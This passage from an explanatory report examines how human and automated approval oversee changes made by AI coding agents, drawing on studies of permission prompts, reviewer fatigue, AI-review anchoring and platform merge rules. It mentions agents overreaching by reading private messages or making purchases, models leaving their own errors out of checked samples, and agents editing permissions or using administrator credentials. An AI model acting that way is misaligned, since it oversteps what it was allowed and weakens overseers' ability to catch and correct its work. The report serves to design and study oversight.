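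Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can establish that a valid approval covers an action, but not that the reviewer or the rule made the right decision. GitHub lists a similar remaining risk, that its agents may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is wrong for the situation. L3M's researchers have proved mathematically that some of its checks behave as specified, for example that a new agent never starts with more authority than its parent. The proofs don't cover the quality of the code an agent writes within its authority.

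Fixed rules can catch harmful code when the harm has a recognizable form. The unauthorized Cline release differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added installation step. A rule that held back any release with a new installation step would have caught it, if npm had applied the rule to every upload. Cline's own pipeline couldn't have caught it, because the release never passed through that pipeline.

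Other mistakes have no recognizable pattern. A static analyser might detect a common timing flaw, but a login fix that wrongly rejects accented letters looks like any other password check.

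## What human approval adds

A person might recognize a harmful change that fixed rules can't detect. Supporters of human approval argue that a person knows things that aren't in the repository, makes different mistakes from a model, bears legal responsibility, and has authority that the pipeline can't grant itself. The main objection is that people approve changes without reviewing them.

### What a 93% acceptance rate shows

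Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful user would have accepted those too, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Two users can accept the same share of requests but differ widely in how many harmful ones they catch. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. One user refuses all 10, along with 60 harmless requests because she would rather do the task another way. Another refuses 70 requests at random, which include 0.7 harmful requests on average. Both accept 93% of requests, but the second user also accepts 93% of the harmful ones on average, while the first accepts none.

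Other evidence partly supports the fatigue explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups).

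Users who turn off approval prompts don't always supervise the agent less, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been watching its work instead of the prompts.

### How often people refuse harmful requests

Researchers can measure carelessness only if they know which requests are harmful. Anthropic's hired testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, but they were working on somebody else's project. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a better approval prompt helps. In the study, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

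| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

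In one scenario, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices. A short approval prompt leaves that out, so even an attentive reviewer can't make the right decision.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing that information is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The analysis was also exploratory. People who see a harmful request only once a month probably check less carefully than volunteers for whom every other request is harmful.

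These results weaken the claim that a person brings different information. Much of what helped the volunteers was in a log, which a model could also read. A person's advantage is information that nobody wrote down, such as what a customer said on the phone or why the team abandoned a similar fix last year. To benefit from it, a project has to choose an approver who knows the work, not just anyone with permission to approve.

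Anthropic's test also counts against the claim that people and models make different errors. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those, but would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Requiring both approvals would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Engineers who know the system might catch many more of the missed commands, but their errors wouldn't be independent of a model's simply because they are human.

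### When reviewers have twice as much to review

People reviewing code have more time and context than people answering permission prompts, but AI has given them more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

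By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Those averages cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | After the increase |
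|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If these shares apply to the early-2025 and April 2026 totals, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review in the later period, and roughly two-thirds more got a written human comment. Reviewers as a group were therefore doing more, but their work grew more slowly than the number of pull requests.

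An approval without a comment may come from someone who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. However, Farrag and Saber cite research by McIntosh and colleagues on three large open-source projects, which found more defects after release in components whose changes got little discussion. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company reverted, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss hidden defects and maintenance problems.

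The company set an explicit target and put no limit on spending on AI tools, so it is probably an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests showing signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused much of it.

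### Whether reviewers become less careful

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that individual reviewers relax as they gain experience. They compared the early and late reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

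Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But improved code would have the same effect, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to write and more reason to approve. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly and that the agents received updates during the study. The results fit the objection that people stop looking, but they don't establish it.

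### What an AI review does to a human one

Reviewers now often see a model's comments before reading the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects what reviewers notice. They planted 48 quality issues in 12 small programs and analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started without an earlier review, a third with a review by GPT-4, and a third with a supposedly automated review that listed every planted issue.

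The developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues without help and also 50% with GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already found 42% on average. If the developers had found half of the remaining issues, the total would have been

42% + 0.5 × 58% = 71%.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review instead added only about 8 percentage points to what it had found. This comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but it suggests that they searched much less thoroughly outside the places GPT-4 had flagged. The number of lines they commented on supports this explanation, with 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers who started without a review.

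The AI review didn't save time either, perhaps because the developers had to check its comments. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and submitted longer reviews, but most of the extra issues were minor. When the supplied review listed every planted issue, developers usually kept them all. Reviewers can therefore benefit a lot from a good AI review, but an incomplete one can make them miss the same issues the model missed.

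The experiment has limits. The developers reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines instead of changes to a large project, and most of the planted issues affected maintenance, not security. The estimate of GPT-4's effect is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from half to almost twice the odds of finding an issue. Current models find more flaws than GPT-4 did, which could make reviewers more efficient or more dependent on them.

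Later studies address related questions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which developers generally preferred to get the AI review at the start, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show whether they found more flaws. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to compare how people read code with and without a label saying that a language model wrote it. The label made them take longer but not look more closely. That experiment concerns AI authorship, not AI reviews. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to defer to automation.

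Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted her own comments. This requires nothing extra and keeps her search for problems independent of the model's. It also protects her from a review that an attacker has corrupted, because she has already read the code by the time she sees that the AI review lists no problems.

### Who may approve a change

Platforms try to ensure that an agent and the person directing it don't count as two parties. On GitHub, Copilot's coding agent can't merge its own pull request. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that these pull requests start as drafts and need human approval before merging. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* confirms that the developer who assigned the task can't supply a required approval herself. (Microsoft's guide goes further and says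 the developer can't approve at all.)

Without this rule, one developer could write a harmful change through Copilot and then approve it as if she were reviewing someone else's work. The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals.

A model can now supply the required approval if a team lets Copilot's reviews count toward it. GitHub released this option as a public preview in September 2026 for enterprises, organizations and individual repositories to turn on. Five days before the announcement, GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A team that uses both features should test whether Copilot's approval can satisfy the requirement for a change that Copilot wrote. If it can, a developer could assign a task and merge the result without anyone else reading it.

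GitHub has also made human approval optional for workflows that run on Copilot coding agent's pull requests, through a setting described in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub still requires approval by default and warns that these workflows may have access to tokens and secrets.

Farrag and Saber compared how four coding agents handle merging, according to their documentation, and found three approaches. Copilot's agent can't merge its own work, and Claude Code in auto mode requires a person to retry the merge. Cursor's documentation describes an agent that can approve changes below a chosen risk threshold, while Devin's only advises that a person check the work.

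A person adds authority that the pipeline lacks only as long as no agent can change the pipeline's permission settings or use an administrator's credentials. That person doesn't have to approve every change to keep this authority. For example, an administrator who lets Copilot approve documentation changes, but can still withdraw that permission, decides what the pipeline may do. If an agent can edit the permission or act through her account, her approval of individual changes provides much less protection.

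### Who answers for a mistake

A company can question, retrain or dismiss a person who approves a harmful change, whereas it can only replace or reconfigure a model. Unlike a model, the person therefore has a reason to be careful, but this helps only if they have enough time and information to review the change properly.

AI providers' contracts leave responsibility with people even when a model does the checking. Treude found that providers give customers the rights to an AI tool's output but also make them responsible for its correctness. Farrag and Saber built on that work by examining 18 policy documents from seven providers. Cursor's terms keep customers responsible even for changes that Cursor's own agent has approved. These contracts don't settle what either party owes to others who are harmed.

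An approval is also weak evidence that anyone fulfilled this responsibility. It shows that someone with the necessary permission approved the change, but not what that person read or understood. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation they collected that records whether a user carried out the evaluation the terms require. They also found that GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change.

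Holding reviewers responsible for the changes they approve can be unfair. Farrag and Saber draw on Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. A reviewer with 40 changes in her queue and a one-line description of each may be in that position. A company that sets her workload and decides what information she sees should share responsibility for what she misses.

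A model's approval does not always satisfy rules that call for a person, even if GitHub counts it. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber note that the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk in themselves, so this duty may not apply to an ordinary software team. NIST's separation-of-duties control refers to "individuals", and Meta excludes code covered by US financial-reporting law from its automatic approval system. A company subject to payment-card or financial-reporting rules should ask its auditor whether a model can serve as the second reviewer before relying on one.

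### Three policies for using people's time

A team has to decide which changes people should read. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | When it is defensible | Who should answer for an error |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | There are few enough changes for people who know the code to read each one properly | The approver, and whoever sets her workload |
| A person approves only irreversible or far-reaching actions | Fixed rules identify those actions, and the team can undo the others quickly | The approver for the actions she reviews, and whoever wrote the rules for the rest |
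| A model approves within fixed limits, and people check a sample later | Errors within the limits are cheap, visible and reversible, and outsiders can't use the route | A named person who sets the limits and can suspend the model's permission |

The case for having a person approve every change depends on how much the extra work affects her attention. In the hypothetical project, reviewers miss 20% of the harmful changes they examine. Design C, the fast lane limited by a fixed path rule, lets through 20.8% of all harmful changes when nobody is attacking. Reviewing every change would be worse than Design C if the extra work raised the miss rate to 21%. If an attacker controls the label, Design C lets through 28%, so reviewing every change is better unless the miss rate rises above 28%.

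A small project with a few changes a day can probably stay within these limits. Reviewers at a company like the one He and colleagues studied are much less likely to. If a team officially requires human approval but gives people no time to read the changes, it in effect has automatic approval, without the restrictions a careful team would put on it. The team could test for this by occasionally giving reviewers changes with known flaws, in a repository that can't release anything, and counting how many flaws they catch.

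Asking people to approve only far-reaching actions saves their attention, but doesn't guarantee that they use it well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analyzed how 113 people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

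Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. When a model handled 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to participants, they blocked 53.9%. Those 10 included all seven overreaching actions, so a person approved every one that got through. Fewer prompts saved about 22 seconds per person but didn't make people noticeably more selective, even though they should have refused seven of the 10 requests they saw. A few of the overreaching actions may have seemed helpful, since most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

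A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests. They blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, the lowest share of the three groups. A team that wants to prevent an action is better off forbidding it than relying on someone to refuse it later.

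The rules should also decide which actions are far-reaching enough to need human approval. If a model decides this, its label can again let an action skip a check. A software team can require human approval for every release, database deletion, permission change and edit to the approval rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. Merging a change to a help page is easy to reverse, but a release isn't, as the Cline incident showed.

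Letting a model approve changes within fixed limits requires the most preparation. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design for such rules, the team must specify which changes a rule covers, what its checks verify, which failures the checks can't detect, and how to undo a mistake. A rule might let documentation changes merge if they touch only listed files and pass all checks, while changes to login code, encryption, dependency lists or deployment scripts always go to a person.

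Reviewing a sample of changes after they merge can show that a model approves too much, but a small sample seldom catches an individual harmful change. In Design A's fast lane, one of 694 changes is harmful. If people review 5% of the changes, about 35, and catch 80% of the harmful ones they see, they have about a 4% chance of finding the harmful one. With one harmful change in every 694, they would have to review about 2,600 changes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an attacker got all ten harmful changes into the lane, the same 5% sample would find at least one about a third of the time, after the changes had merged.

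A person should choose the sample at random, because a model that selects its own work for checking may leave out the cases it got wrong. The team also has to decide in advance what it will do if the sample includes a harmful change. At a minimum, the named owner should suspend automatic approval for that kind of change, review the recent ones that nobody has read, and withdraw any release that contains one of them.
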